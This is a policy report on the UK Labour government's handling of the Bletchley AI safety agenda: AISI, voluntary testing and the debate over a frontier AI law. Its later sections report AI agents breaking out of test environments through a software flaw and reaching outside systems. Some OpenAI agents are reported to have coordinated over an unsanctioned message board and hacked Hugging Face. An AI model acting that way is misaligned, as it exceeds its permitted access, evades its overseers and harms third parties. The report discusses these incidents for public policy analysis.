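# What the Labour government did with the Bletchley AI safety agenda after July 2024

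## What the Labour government took over in July 2024

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government hosted the AI Safety Summit, a meeting of governments and technology companies, on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre. It covered frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, which only a handful of companies can build. The summit produced an international declaration and a testing plan that leading developers endorsed. Britain also gained a new state institute to do the testing, and a scientific report on risk was commissioned. Eight months later the Conservatives lost a general election. Labour took office on 5 July 2024 under Keir Starmer, whom Andy Burnham replaced as prime minister in July 2026. There is dispute over how much of Sunak's legacy, the Bletchley agenda, Labour kept.

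### What the Bletchley summit produced

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed the declaration, which the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The signatories included the United States, China, India, Brazil, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia. They wrote that frontier models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberate or accidental, and that they were especially worried about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation.

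The signatories then agreed a two-part agenda. They would build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, and each country would write its own risk-based policies, which might differ with "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". That wording left every signatory free to legislate or not. The declaration created no organisation and imposed no penalties, so a government could honour it by funding research and attending the next meeting. New Zealand joined in October 2024, three months after Labour took office.

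A smaller group discussed testing on the second day. Ten countries and the EU took part, along with Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. China did not take part. The chair's statement, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), records agreement that new models need rigorous assessment before and after deployment, and that governments have a role in seeing that outside evaluations happen. The UK government presented this in a press release as a move away from leaving safety judgements "solely with the companies".

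The statement is more cautious than the press release. No company committed to handing over a particular model by a particular date, and no government committed to making one do so. The participants also tied each government's role in evaluation mainly to models developed in its own country, though governments elsewhere kept their responsibility to protect their citizens. Eight of the ten companies were American, so Britain, which had convened the meeting, was not the home country for most of the models that mattered.

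Britain's own contribution was the AI Safety Institute (AISI), renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Sunak's government had announced a Frontier AI Taskforce in April 2023 and given it an initial £100 million. In November, as ministers explained in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the Taskforce became the institute, with Ian Hogarth staying on as chair. The £100 million had been for the Taskforce's whole mission, which also included finding new uses for AI in public services. That work remained a policy function of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) rather than moving to the institute.

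Labour inherited the previous government's promise to continue the Taskforce's 2024–25 funding as an annual sum until the end of the decade, provided the institute could show that it still needed public money at that level.

AISI had three jobs: evaluating advanced models, doing its own safety research, and passing information between governments, companies and researchers. Ministers expected the early evaluations to cover four areas:

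- help that a model could give to people planning cyberattacks, biological or chemical weapons, or disinformation campaigns
- harm to society, such as biased outputs or damage to democracy
- the strength of a model's safeguards against determined misuse
- loss of control, for instance a model that deceives its operators, copies itself or adapts to human attempts to intervene

Ministers also wrote that "both AI safety and security are in scope", a line worth remembering in the later argument over the institute's name.

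Ministers said that AISI was "not a regulator", would not certify any system as safe, and would take no responsibility for decisions to release one. It also had no right of access to companies' systems. Leading companies had pledged to give its predecessor, the Taskforce, "priority access", but ministers wrote only that they would seek the same for AISI.

Early evidence on that access was mixed. In February 2024, the government reported in *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024) that AISI had begun testing. In May, Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cited a late-April Politico report that three of four major developers had not yet given AISI the pre-deployment access they promised at Bletchley. The two accounts are compatible, because AISI could test models already on the market without special permission. But they suggest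 that pre-release testing, the most novel of the Bletchley promises, was also the least settled when Labour took office.

The summit's remaining product was a "State of the Science" report on the capabilities and risks of advanced AI. Sunak's government asked Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair the group of academics who would write it. Countries that had attended the summit would supply an advisory panel. AISI would house the secretariat, so the report depended in practice on the institute's survival. Bengio's group was to summarise existing research and make no policy recommendations, which probably helped governments with opposed views on regulation to support the report.

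### What the Seoul summit added

Britain and South Korea hosted a second summit in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. Its main result was the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a more detailed set of company promises. Sixteen companies signed, including Zhipu.ai from China and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024).

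Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. The framework would define thresholds, the levels of severe risk that the company would consider intolerable without adequate safeguards, and explain how the company planned to stay below them. If no safeguard could keep a model's risk below the threshold, the company promised not to develop or deploy the model. Companies also promised to assign internal responsibility for these commitments and to tell the public how they were carrying them out, except where doing so would increase the risk or reveal sensitive commercial information.

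These commitments are more specific than anything the companies accepted at Bletchley. They are still described as "voluntary commitments" in AGORA's copy of the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and the signatories reserved the right to change their approach if they explained why in public. The text is loose on outside testing. It says companies should consider the results of external evaluations "as appropriate", including evaluations by their home governments, defined as the governments of the countries where they have their headquarters. For OpenAI and Anthropic, that is the US government. Nothing in the commitments obliged an American developer to give AISI access to an unreleased model.

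Even supporters of the commitments saw them as a step towards law. Bengio welcomed them and said in the same press release that they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". Dan Hendrycks, safety adviser to xAI, thought they helped lay the foundation for "concrete domestic regulation".

Governments signed two papers of their own, which the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces. In one, the leaders of ten countries and the EU said they intended to build an international network for the science of AI safety, whose natural members would be bodies like AISI. In the other, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on defining when the risks from a frontier model become severe, and gave help with chemical or biological weapons and the evasion of human oversight as examples. The UK government's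 *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024) notes that China took part in person, but China signed neither paper.

The first real test of the Seoul promises came under Labour, because much of the work was due between the British election and the Paris summit of February 2025. By the summit, the companies were supposed to deliver their frameworks, and Bengio's group, which had published an interim report by the time of the Seoul meeting, was supposed to deliver the final one. Ministers also hoped to have proposals on thresholds ready by then.

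### The Conservative position on law

Sunak's government had chosen not to write a general AI law. In a March 2023 white paper, it set out five broad principles, including safety and transparency, and left existing regulators to apply them in their own sectors. In its consultation response, published on 6 February 2024, it conceded that this approach might miss significant risks from the most capable general-purpose models, whose developers did not clearly fall under any sector regulator.

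The previous UK government wrote that AI would "ultimately require legislative action in every country once understanding of risk has matured". Ministers outlined possible binding rules that would apply only to the few developers of the most powerful systems. The threshold would be based on the computing power used in training and on tests of capability, and the rules might include duties on transparency, risk management and corporate governance. Ministers also acknowledged that competition between companies could weaken voluntary promises, since commercial incentives might not always match the public good.

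But they would not act yet. Rules made too early, they argued, could miss the real risks, go out of date quickly or stifle innovation. Before legislating, the government would want to establish that:

- existing safeguards were no longer adequate, and it had identified targeted measures that would help
- it could not be confident that all the relevant companies would carry out the voluntary measures effectively
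- existing legal powers could not deal with the risk
- binding rules would reduce the risk significantly without "unduly dampening innovation and competition"

The list is demanding, so a government that preferred to wait could usually find a condition that had not been met. The Conservatives had argued for a frontier AI law and outlined one, but they left office without setting a date for it.

### Two separate tests

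Labour went into the 2024 election promising binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful AI models. This promise was Labour's own, as Sunak's ministers had not introduced a frontier AI bill or committed to introducing one.

Whether Labour preserved the Bletchley agenda is therefore a separate question from whether it kept its promise to legislate. A government could keep the institute running, maintain its access to models and continue the summits without passing a law. That would preserve everything it inherited but break its promise to voters. The institute's survival is therefore not proof that Labour kept its word, nor is the missing bill proof that it abandoned the Bletchley agenda.

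Nothing Labour inherited had a basis in an Act of Parliament. Ministers could reorganise or close the AI Safety Institute by their own decision, and companies could stop cooperating without breaking any law, though legislation could have changed both.

The inheritance itself has four parts:

1. A state testing institute: AISI, with public money, its own researchers, and a remit that runs from criminal misuse to loss of control.
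2. Voluntary pre-release testing, under which companies let AISI examine models before the public can use them, together with the safety frameworks that companies promised at Seoul.
3. A shared scientific assessment of risk, in the form of the international report that Bengio chairs.
4. International summits on frontier AI, with Britain in a leading role and China at the table, and the cooperation between national institutes that grew out of them.

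### Events and office-holders since July 2024

Responsibility for these four parts has changed hands several times. Peter Kyle was Labour's first technology secretary. Liz Kendall replaced him in September 2025 (UK government, *Ministerial appointments*, 2025), and both left the government when Burnham formed his own. Burnham abolished DSIT, so nobody has held the post since. AISI and AI strategy moved to the Cabinet Office under the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*.

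The minister for AI is now Kanishka Narayan, who attends Cabinet and, according to the UK government's *Ministerial Appointments* (2026), divides the job between the Cabinet Office and the business department. James Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, doubted how much AI policy Narayan would oversee day to day. Narayan openly acknowledges the Conservative inheritance, writing in *Artificial intelligence update* (2026), a statement to Parliament, that AISI "grew out of the commitments made at Bletchley Park".

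Burnham has since turned to Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of large economies. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Ana-Maria Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the prime minister wants to use it to broker a global agreement on AI. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that by December the government was putting that agreement ahead of a domestic law.

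| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 July 2024 | Keir Starmer becomes prime minister and appoints Peter Kyle technology secretary |
| 23 October 2024 | New Zealand joins the Bletchley declaration |
| January 2025 | The government adopts the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a programme for growth |
| February 2025 | Britain and the United States decline to sign the Paris declaration; AISI becomes the AI Security Institute |
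| 5 September 2025 | Liz Kendall replaces Kyle as technology secretary |
| 20 July 2026 | Andy Burnham replaces Starmer as prime minister |
| 22 July 2026 | The government sets out the break-up of DSIT and AISI's move to the Cabinet Office |
| 7 September 2026 | Narayan reports to Parliament on a summer of incidents involving AI agents |
| September 2026 | Burnham says that Britain will seek a global AI agreement through the G20 |
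| Early December 2026 | The government has still not introduced a frontier AI bill |

People hold four competing views of this record. Ministers defend keeping the institute while holding back the law. Supporters of the binding law that Labour promised think voluntary arrangements cannot replace it. Those who put growth first, in the spirit of the AI Opportunities Action Plan, think building and using AI is the more urgent task for Britain. Critics of the shift from "safety" to "security" argue that Labour kept the institute but narrowed its purpose.

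## The ministers' case for keeping the institute and holding back the law

Labour ministers have kept AISI but have not brought in a law to bind the companies whose models it tests. At first they planned to do both. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) recalls that the manifesto promised "binding regulation", and in November 2024 Peter Kyle was still promising a law within a year. He said it was needed because "citizens need to know that we are mitigating the potential risks", according to Slashdot's *UK Will Legislate Against AI Risks in Next Year, Pledges Kyle*. Kanishka Narayan and Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, later made most of the case against legislating.

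Pieced together from speeches, interviews and parliamentary answers, the ministers' argument runs like this:

1. Few of the companies that train frontier models are British, so Parliament has little hold over how they build them.
2. Britain's influence on AI safety therefore depends on its expertise.
3. To stay expert, AISI has to examine new models early, ideally before release.
4. AISI gets that access through the goodwill of the companies and the US government.
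5. If Britain passed a law on its own, it could lose access.
6. Existing law and stronger cyber security rules can deal with the most urgent risks in the meantime.

Ministers conclude that Britain should keep the institute, hold back the law and seek an international agreement, which Burnham calls the Manchester Compact.

### Expertise in place of size

In July 2026 Narayan told MPs that the government was not trying to spend a lot of public money on a frontier language model. The United States had 75% of the world's data centre capacity, he said, and Britain "barely features on the table". In the transcript, the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026), he proposed instead that Britain buy enough of the things it cannot make, such as Nvidia's chips, and spread its orders among more suppliers. It would also build up its strength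 in a few chosen fields, including "trust and safety". Narayan called this building "leverage". AISI suits the plan because it gives Britain something that companies and other governments may want, without the expense of training a frontier model.

Even MPs who want a law accept that Britain is in a weak position. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, chaired by the Labour MP Liam Byrne, says in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that most of the leading models come from American and Chinese firms outside Britain's "jurisdictional reach". The obvious exception, London-based Google DeepMind, belongs to an American company.

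But a country can regulate what companies sell to its people even when it cannot regulate what they build abroad, so a British law would be limited but not pointless. Constantin (2026), in *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models*, reports that Byrne thinks Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

In an October speech at Imperial College London, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), Narayan used a historical example to argue for putting expertise first. He said Parliament's early laws to protect children in the mills achieved little because the state could not enforce them. In 1833 Parliament created a factory inspectorate, with four inspectors for thousands of mills. Narayan concluded that protecting people takes expert institutions as well as laws.

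This is a good argument for funding AISI, whose staff includes more than 100 technical specialists, but a weaker one for delaying a law. The Factory Act that created the inspectors also gave them the power to enter mills, whereas AISI needs a company's permission to examine an unreleased model.

### Access that depends on goodwill

Ministers do not claim that AISI's access is secure. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to Parliament on 12 October, Narayan (2026) said the government had spent several weeks working with companies and the US government "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release. The talks took place at Dumfries House in Scotland, where the King hosted AI developers, and at the United Nations in New York. Narayan confirmed that AISI was evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

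At the July hearing, Byrne said that the United States had delayed Britain's access to some advanced models in recent weeks. Narayan replied by talking about chips and sovereignty, and did not dispute the delay.

Ministers can cite this episode to show how easily Britain could lose access, and so why it should avoid provoking Washington or the companies. Supporters of a frontier AI law can point out that the delay happened when Britain had none, so holding back the law did not prevent it. The committee similarly wrote in its November report that voluntary cooperation "does not guarantee access to new models before release".

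### Reynolds's BBC interview

Reynolds made the fullest public case against a law on 6 December 2026, on the BBC programme *Sunday with Laura Kuenssberg*. He rejected calls for a law to slow or regulate frontier AI, and said independent testing before release should not become a legal duty. According to Constantin, the Financial Times reported him as saying that such a duty would be counter-productive. Reynolds told the BBC that the difficulty would come if Britain took "a regulatory, a legal step" and, as a result, "lost access to the frontier models".

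He also doubted that a law would work. He said it was "not as easy" as passing a law and watching the risks disappear, according to Corbett's (2026) Press Association report, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*. He explained in Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) that frontier development is concentrated in the United States and China. Reynolds saw much of the race as a contest between those two powers, and thought that having rules but nobody to regulate was as bad as having all the players and no rules.

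Shortly before the interview, Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, had called for testing before release to become the norm. Reynolds did not strictly contradict her, since testing could become the norm without being compulsory. But he ruled out making it compulsory, which was the most direct way to establish it.

Reynolds seems to have been talking about the whole country's access to advanced models. IBTimes UK's *UK Business Secretary Opposes Calls for New AI Law* (2026) describes his concern as being cut off from technology developed abroad. Officials have a narrower worry. According to Constantin, the Guardian reported that they fear AISI could lose its early access to American tools if a new regulator is created.

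It is easier to imagine a company refusing to send AISI unreleased models than leaving the British market, because refusing would lose it little income. It would also lose AISI's help in finding faults, which may or may not matter to it. So evidence that companies would keep selling in Britain under a new law would not show that they would keep cooperating with AISI.

The warning about lost access also seems to conflict with the claim that a British law would have little effect, because American companies would have no reason to withdraw if the law could not reach them. The two claims could both be true if the law would bind companies' business in Britain but not their work at home. Companies would then have to choose between complying and leaving, depending partly on how much Britain is worth to them. Washington could also object to a British law even if the companies were willing to follow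 it. Reynolds's quoted words do not show which of these he expects, or how likely he thinks it is.

While she was technology secretary, Liz Kendall made a related argument that a pause in AI development would leave the technology to be "exploited by other nations to their advantage and our disadvantage". The campaign group PauseAI quotes this in *UK Technology Secretary overlooks risks posed by AI* and replies that it wants an international pause on the most powerful systems, not a British one. Kendall's point does not easily apply to a testing law, which, unlike a pause, would let developers keep building new models.

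### When a law would be "necessary"

Narayan has been less categorical than Reynolds. Narayan (2026) wrote to Byrne on 23 September 2026 that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". At the Labour conference a few days later, he said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". In his Imperial College speech on 12 October, he promised, "We will legislate wherever necessary."

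The refusal and the pledge are consistent, since a minister can sensibly choose to legislate only when necessary. Neither statement, though, includes a test for when a law is necessary. The Conservatives' conditions of February 2024 were demanding, but outsiders could at least argue about whether events had met them, which they cannot do with Narayan's pledge.

The government refused to support a bill from the backbencher Alex Sobel to ban the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human abilities and might escape human control. Figueiredo (2026) reported for the news service MLex that the government said a ban was not the "right approach" but left room for narrower measures on national security. Narayan's examples of decisive action in the October speech were a ban on using AI to make intimate images of women and girls without their consent, and a planned social media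 ban for under-16s. Both deal with how people use technology rather than how companies develop frontier models.

Ministers have so far preferred to make requests of those companies. In the Cabinet Office press release *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), Narayan told them, "If you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system." The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) says that Burnham asked companies to be "transparent and responsible" and offered AISI's help with independent evaluation. Companies are not legally required to comply with either request.

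Reynolds's argument makes the pledge harder to interpret. Narayan's words suggest that the government would legislate if the danger grew enough. Reynolds objects that a testing law passed by one country would backfire. Greater danger would not remove that objection and might strengthen it, because losing the ability to examine the models would then matter more.

The danger seems to have grown. On 30 November Burnham read MPs part of a letter in which AISI warned that AI capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them, though it called this highly uncertain. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) contains the transcript. Six days later Reynolds rejected a legal duty to test. On his reasoning, such a law would probably be acceptable if other countries committed to act too.

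### The claim that copyright law already bans frontier training

Narayan justified his refusal to bring in a bill for its own sake by telling the conference audience that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence. He said the country lacked the energy and data centres to build such a system, and that copyright law made it "currently illegal" to develop a frontier language model based on the transformer, the design behind today's leading models.

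John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, disagrees with the second part. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) quotes him as saying that Narayan was "overstating the position under English law". Developers may train a model on material they own or have licensed. Copying other material without permission may infringe copyright, but this is unlikely to be a crime, and the owners normally have to sue in the civil courts. Buyers said Narayan was in practice describing how difficult and expensive it is to obtain rights over very large datasets.

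A developer with enough money could therefore lawfully train a frontier model in Britain. A developer without licences would risk a lawsuit, which might deter it, but no official would be responsible for stopping it.

Gregor Schmid, a partner at the law firm Taylor Wessing, said British courts had come closest to testing the question in *Getty Images v Stability AI*. Getty, a picture agency, originally claimed that Stability AI had copied its images to train Stable Diffusion, an image generator. By the trial, Getty accepted that there was no evidence of training in Britain and dropped the claim.

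The Getty case points to a larger problem with Narayan's argument. Restricting training in Britain does not stop companies from training models in the United States and offering them to British users, and these are the models Reynolds is anxious not to lose. Copyright law is also a poor safety measure, because a model trained entirely on licensed text could be just as dangerous as any other.

The shortage of data centres is a practical obstacle rather than a ban, and the government is trying to reduce it. Narayan told MPs in July that he had negotiated for 100,000 AI chips to be installed in Britain. The main risks come from systems built elsewhere, so even if he is right that nobody is about to build superintelligence in Britain, that is weak evidence that the country needs no law.

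### Existing regulators and cyber security rules

Ministers also argue that Britain has some protection without a frontier AI bill. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a parliamentary answer from April, Narayan (2026) said that nearly all AI systems should be regulated where people use them. This means existing regulators would deal with AI in their own fields, as they did under the Conservatives. AISI supplies them with evidence, and Narayan told a parliamentary committee that it often speaks to Ofcom, the communications regulator, according to a UK Parliament transcript. Reynolds defended the same sector-by-sector approach in December, according to EconoTimes' *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight* (2026).

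The main new legislation is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was in the House of Lords in October. It would tighten security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, and extend them to data centres and managed IT providers. Organisations would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Ministers are also considering whether the new rules should cover near misses and loss of control.

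The government is also working on its own defences. In two pilot programmes, officials used AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in the software of 18 departments. Ministers have committed £115 million to two other programmes. One is on AI and biosecurity, and the other is on responding to incidents involving AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision.

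These measures address a pressing danger. Narayan said in October that a major cyber attack on Britain, like a recent one on Australian healthcare, was "likely, if not inevitable" (Woollacott, 2026, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*). Hospitals need better defences whoever attacks them, and Parliament can require them without asking a foreign company for anything.

They do less about the source of the problem. In September Narayan described the summer's incidents to Parliament. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had reported cases in which agents went beyond their operators' intentions during testing or development. One agent used an unknown software flaw to break out of an isolated test environment, and others reached real systems outside. Narayan wrote that existing security practices and thorough monitoring would "almost certainly" have prevented the incidents.

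Ministers can take this to mean that good practice is enough, although some of the world's best-resourced developers, and AISI, had not followed the good practice already available. Narayan also wrote that the affected organisations had met their own countries' cyber security standards, so rules for potential victims did not keep the agents out. The cyber bill is aimed at those who run important services and is no substitute for a duty on developers to contain their systems.

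### What evidence could settle

Some of the ministers' factual claims are not disputed, such as that most leading developers are foreign-owned. It is harder to know how much early access to models adds to AISI's expertise, since AISI can also study them after release. A record of the faults that AISI found and companies fixed before release would help show how much.

Whether Britain would lose access because of a law is also a question of fact, but the answer depends on what the law requires. Companies might accept a duty to share test results and still resist a regulator with the power to block a release. How they behave in places with binding rules is relevant evidence. A published government assessment would be too, but ministers have been slow to offer one. In October 2025 they were asked in Parliament for an assessment of how mandatory testing would affect the risk to the public. Narayan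 (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied that AISI tested models in voluntary collaboration with developers and had tested more than 30, but did not say what a mandatory system would change.

Other parts are value judgements. Suppose everyone agreed that a testing law carried a one-in-ten chance of ending AISI's early access. A minister who sees AISI's tests as Britain's best protection might think the risk too high, while someone who thinks the tests are of little use unless the state can act on the results might accept it. They could also disagree about how much danger the public should bear while Britain waits for other countries, and how much weight to give a manifesto promise.

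## The case for the binding law Labour had promised

Supporters of a frontier AI law mostly share the ministers' high opinion of AISI, but they object that its researchers can find a serious danger in a model and then do little except tell the company that made it. Liam Byrne and Chi Onwurah, Labour MPs who each chair a Commons committee, press the government on this point. So do Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches how data and AI affect society, and the campaign group ControlAI. They want different laws, some much broader than the one Labour promised, but they agree that a company should not make the final decision on whether its own product is safe.

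### What companies decide for themselves

Under the Seoul commitments, each company chooses the level of risk it considers intolerable, tests its own models and judges whether they have passed. It also decides whether AISI may check. Some companies may do this carefully, but they all lose money when a release is late.

Suppose AISI finds that a new model gives useful help with making a biological weapon, and that its safeguards fail after repeated attempts to bypass them. The developer replies that its own tests show an acceptable risk. It could release the model the next day without breaking any law. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which Byrne chairs, was describing this kind of case when it warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action "when public and company safety assessments differ".

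A company can also avoid the argument by never sending AISI the model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, praise the institute's record but write that its way of working, which relies on early access, "has been under threat". The problem predates Labour. Rowe's *MPs on AI* reports that, before the 2024 election, the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked the next government to name any developer that had refused AISI early access. Publicity is about the strongest penalty possible in a voluntary system, and one developer has since released a model that AISI had not tested.

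Onwurah now chairs that committee. In a letter of 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she asked Narayan about one of the summer's incidents, in which several OpenAI agents had used an unsanctioned message board to communicate, escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets. She asked what reporting requirements applied, whether they were adequate, and whether the government still thought voluntary commitments were enough.

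Other industries put the burden of proof on the seller. In *Safe before sale* (2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute looked to American drug regulation, under which a company must satisfy the Food and Drug Administration that a medicine is safe and effective before selling it. Business Quarter reported that Metreweli, the MI6 chief, drew a similar comparison with aviation and medicines in her call for testing, which covered models that anyone can download.

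The comparison with drug regulation is useful for deciding who should carry the burden of proof, but less useful for deciding how they should meet it. A drug trial tests a medicine for a particular condition, whereas people can use a frontier model for almost anything. There is no agreed set of tests that would show such a model to be safe, so a law would also have to decide what counts as enough evidence.

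### The committee's ten gaps

Byrne's committee made the most detailed case for legislation. At a hearing on 13 October 2026, former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic said they had left over safety concerns. The MPs then put this evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, before questioning AISI and senior officials. Byrne said afterwards that "we cannot allow AI companies freedom to unleash dangers they cannot control" (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026).

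The committee published its report, *Guardrails for growth*, on 18 November. Seven of its 11 members are Labour MPs, two are Conservatives and two are Liberal Democrats, so much of the criticism comes from the government's own side. They identified ten gaps in Britain's arrangements:

1. Acceptable risk: Britain has no agreed definition of which harms matter or how much risk is too much.
2. Access to models: no public body has a legal power to demand one for testing.
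3. Independent verification: developers can make claims about safety without having an outsider check them.
4. Use inside the company: controls are too weak on how developers train, contain and use powerful models before releasing them.
5. Evidence before release: developers do not have to show that a model is safe before they put it on the market.
6. Incident reporting: developers have no general duty to tell the authorities when something goes wrong.
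7. Power to stop: the authorities cannot restrict or halt the deployment of a dangerous model.
8. Irreversible release: safeguards are too weak for models that a developer cannot recall, such as open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run.
9. Liability and redress: people harmed by AI lack adequate ways to hold someone responsible and obtain a remedy.
10. Whistleblowers: people who report dangers from inside a company have too little protection.

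Closing several of these gaps individually would achieve little. If AISI could demand a model but nobody could stop its release, the institute would learn about more dangers without being able to prevent them. A power to stop a release would also be hard to use without a definition of unacceptable risk, because a company could challenge the decision as arbitrary. Neither power would help with an agent that escapes during development, months before the company plans to sell anything, which is why the committee's concern with internal use matters. The Hugging Face incident happened in a test, so a law that dealt only with finished products would not have applied to it.

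The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, found in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that large developers have too much freedom to pass legal responsibility to the organisations that use their systems. Those organisations often have less money and are less able to spot faults. A hospital that buys an AI system, for example, cannot retrain the model but may be held liable for any harm the model causes. Making developers liable would give them a reason to reduce risks even where the regulator had not written a rule.

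Byrne's committee does not expect one Act to solve everything. It suggests that Britain may need five approaches together:

- targeted laws against known risks
- a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm
- digital rights, with remedies for people whose rights are infringed
- criminal penalties for misusing models to cause harm
- an international convention on AI safety

This is far more than Labour's manifesto promised. The wider programme could protect more people, but it would take longer to draft and give more industries a reason to oppose it. A government that wanted to move quickly could start with access, incident reporting and a power to stop, and leave digital rights for later.

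### A regulator separate from AISI

The committee wants a regulator separate from AISI, partly to preserve the voluntary cooperation and the ability to recruit skilled people that the institute relies on. Companies may be more willing to discuss a fault with researchers who cannot fine them for it. Britain makes a similar division in aviation, where one body investigates accidents to learn from them and another regulates airlines.

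Separation would also avoid a conflict of interest. AISI helps developers find and repair weaknesses in their models. If it then had to decide whether those models could go on sale, it would be judging the results of its own advice.

A regulator with powers to fill the ten gaps could first publish the levels of risk that developers must stay below and require them to submit evidence before a release. If the evidence looked doubtful, it could order the company to give testers access. It could then allow the release, allow it with conditions, or block it. It would also receive reports of serious incidents before and after the release. Ministers and Parliament would set the limits of these powers, because the committee thinks decisions about acceptable risk belong with a government "accountable to Parliament".

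The division would probably be less clear in practice. The regulator would need people who understand frontier models, and AISI has already recruited many of those willing to work for the state. If the regulator relied on AISI's tests instead, companies would soon realise that a frank conversation with the institute could lead to an order from the regulator. Parliament could limit this by specifying in law when AISI must pass on what it learns, but it could hardly tell the institute to keep quiet about an imminent danger.

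### How the other proposals differ

Lord Holmes introduced his private member's bill, the Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill, in November 2023, before Labour took office. The Lords passed it in May 2024, but the general election ended its progress shortly afterwards. He reintroduced it in March 2025.

The bill would create an AI Authority to coordinate existing regulators, look for gaps between their responsibilities and accredit independent auditors. Businesses that develop, deploy or use AI would have to appoint an AI officer responsible for its safe and ethical use. Anyone training a model would have to tell the Authority what third-party data and intellectual property they had used.

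Holmes's bill would therefore cover many more businesses than a frontier AI law, but it is less specific about the most dangerous models. It does not create a power to test frontier systems before release and block those that fail. Its Authority would help a bank regulator and a health regulator treat AI consistently. Byrne's committee is more concerned about a developer releasing a model that no existing regulator can stop.

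Onwurah's proposal is narrower than either. She would bar companies that skip testing from selling their models in Britain. That would give developers a commercial reason to cooperate without requiring officials to seize a model or send inspectors to California. But unless the law also said which results were acceptable, a company could legally sell a model that had been tested and found dangerous.

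The Joint Committee on Human Rights wants a wider law covering the whole supply chain, with a single regulator that has the "teeth to ensure enforcement". Its chair, the Labour MP Alex Sobel, argued in the committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) that no country yet has an approach to AI that is fit for purpose. The committee is largely concerned with harms from how people use AI, such as sexualised deepfakes, facial recognition in public places and the profiling of prisoners, and testing unreleased frontier models would do little about these.

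On 8 September 2026, Sobel introduced a separate bill that would ban the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence. Three days later, ControlAI published a letter from more than 70 MPs and peers asking Burnham to back the bill. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports that the signatories came from several parties and included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service.

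Testing makes sense if developers can build very powerful systems safely and the state needs to check that they have. ControlAI's campaign for a ban assumes that some systems are too dangerous to build at all. A politician could support both policies, with tests for today's models and a ban on more powerful ones, though someone would have to define where the ban begins.

### Why OpenAI might want to be regulated

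Some of the companies that a law would bind say they want one. In September 2026 OpenAI asked the US Congress for mandatory national rules based on what a model can do. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, reports that the company wanted testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reporting and "pre-deployment evaluation gates", meaning checks before a model's release. These measures cover several of the gaps that Byrne's committee later found in Britain.

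Representatives of OpenAI and Anthropic then urged British lawmakers at a parliamentary session in October to regulate AI, according to InternetUA's *OpenAI та Anthropic закликали британських законодавців регулювати ШІ* (2026), which summarises a Wired report.

A company that sincerely supports a binding law can still gain from it. If OpenAI spends six weeks testing a model and a rival spends two, the rival gets its product out first. A law that required the same testing of both would remove that advantage. OpenAI already has the staff to run safety evaluations, so requiring them might cost it less than it would cost a competitor that had only just reached the frontier. A company that helps write the rules can also argue for tests like the ones it already uses.

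The rules could also protect developers. If a model causes harm, its developer could point out that it followed an official procedure, which might help in court or at least with the public. These benefits to developers don't make the rules bad for everyone else, but MPs should check whether a proposal would let a regulator overrule the company or would mainly approve decisions the company had already made.

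OpenAI's request makes it harder to argue that frontier developers could never accept compulsory checks, but it is weaker evidence that they would accept British ones. OpenAI asked the US government for a single national system, and it might object to a second set of tests in Britain with different standards and dates. Britain could reduce the burden by recognising American results, but it would then depend on the quality of American testing and on the US government's willingness to share the details.

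### Public opinion

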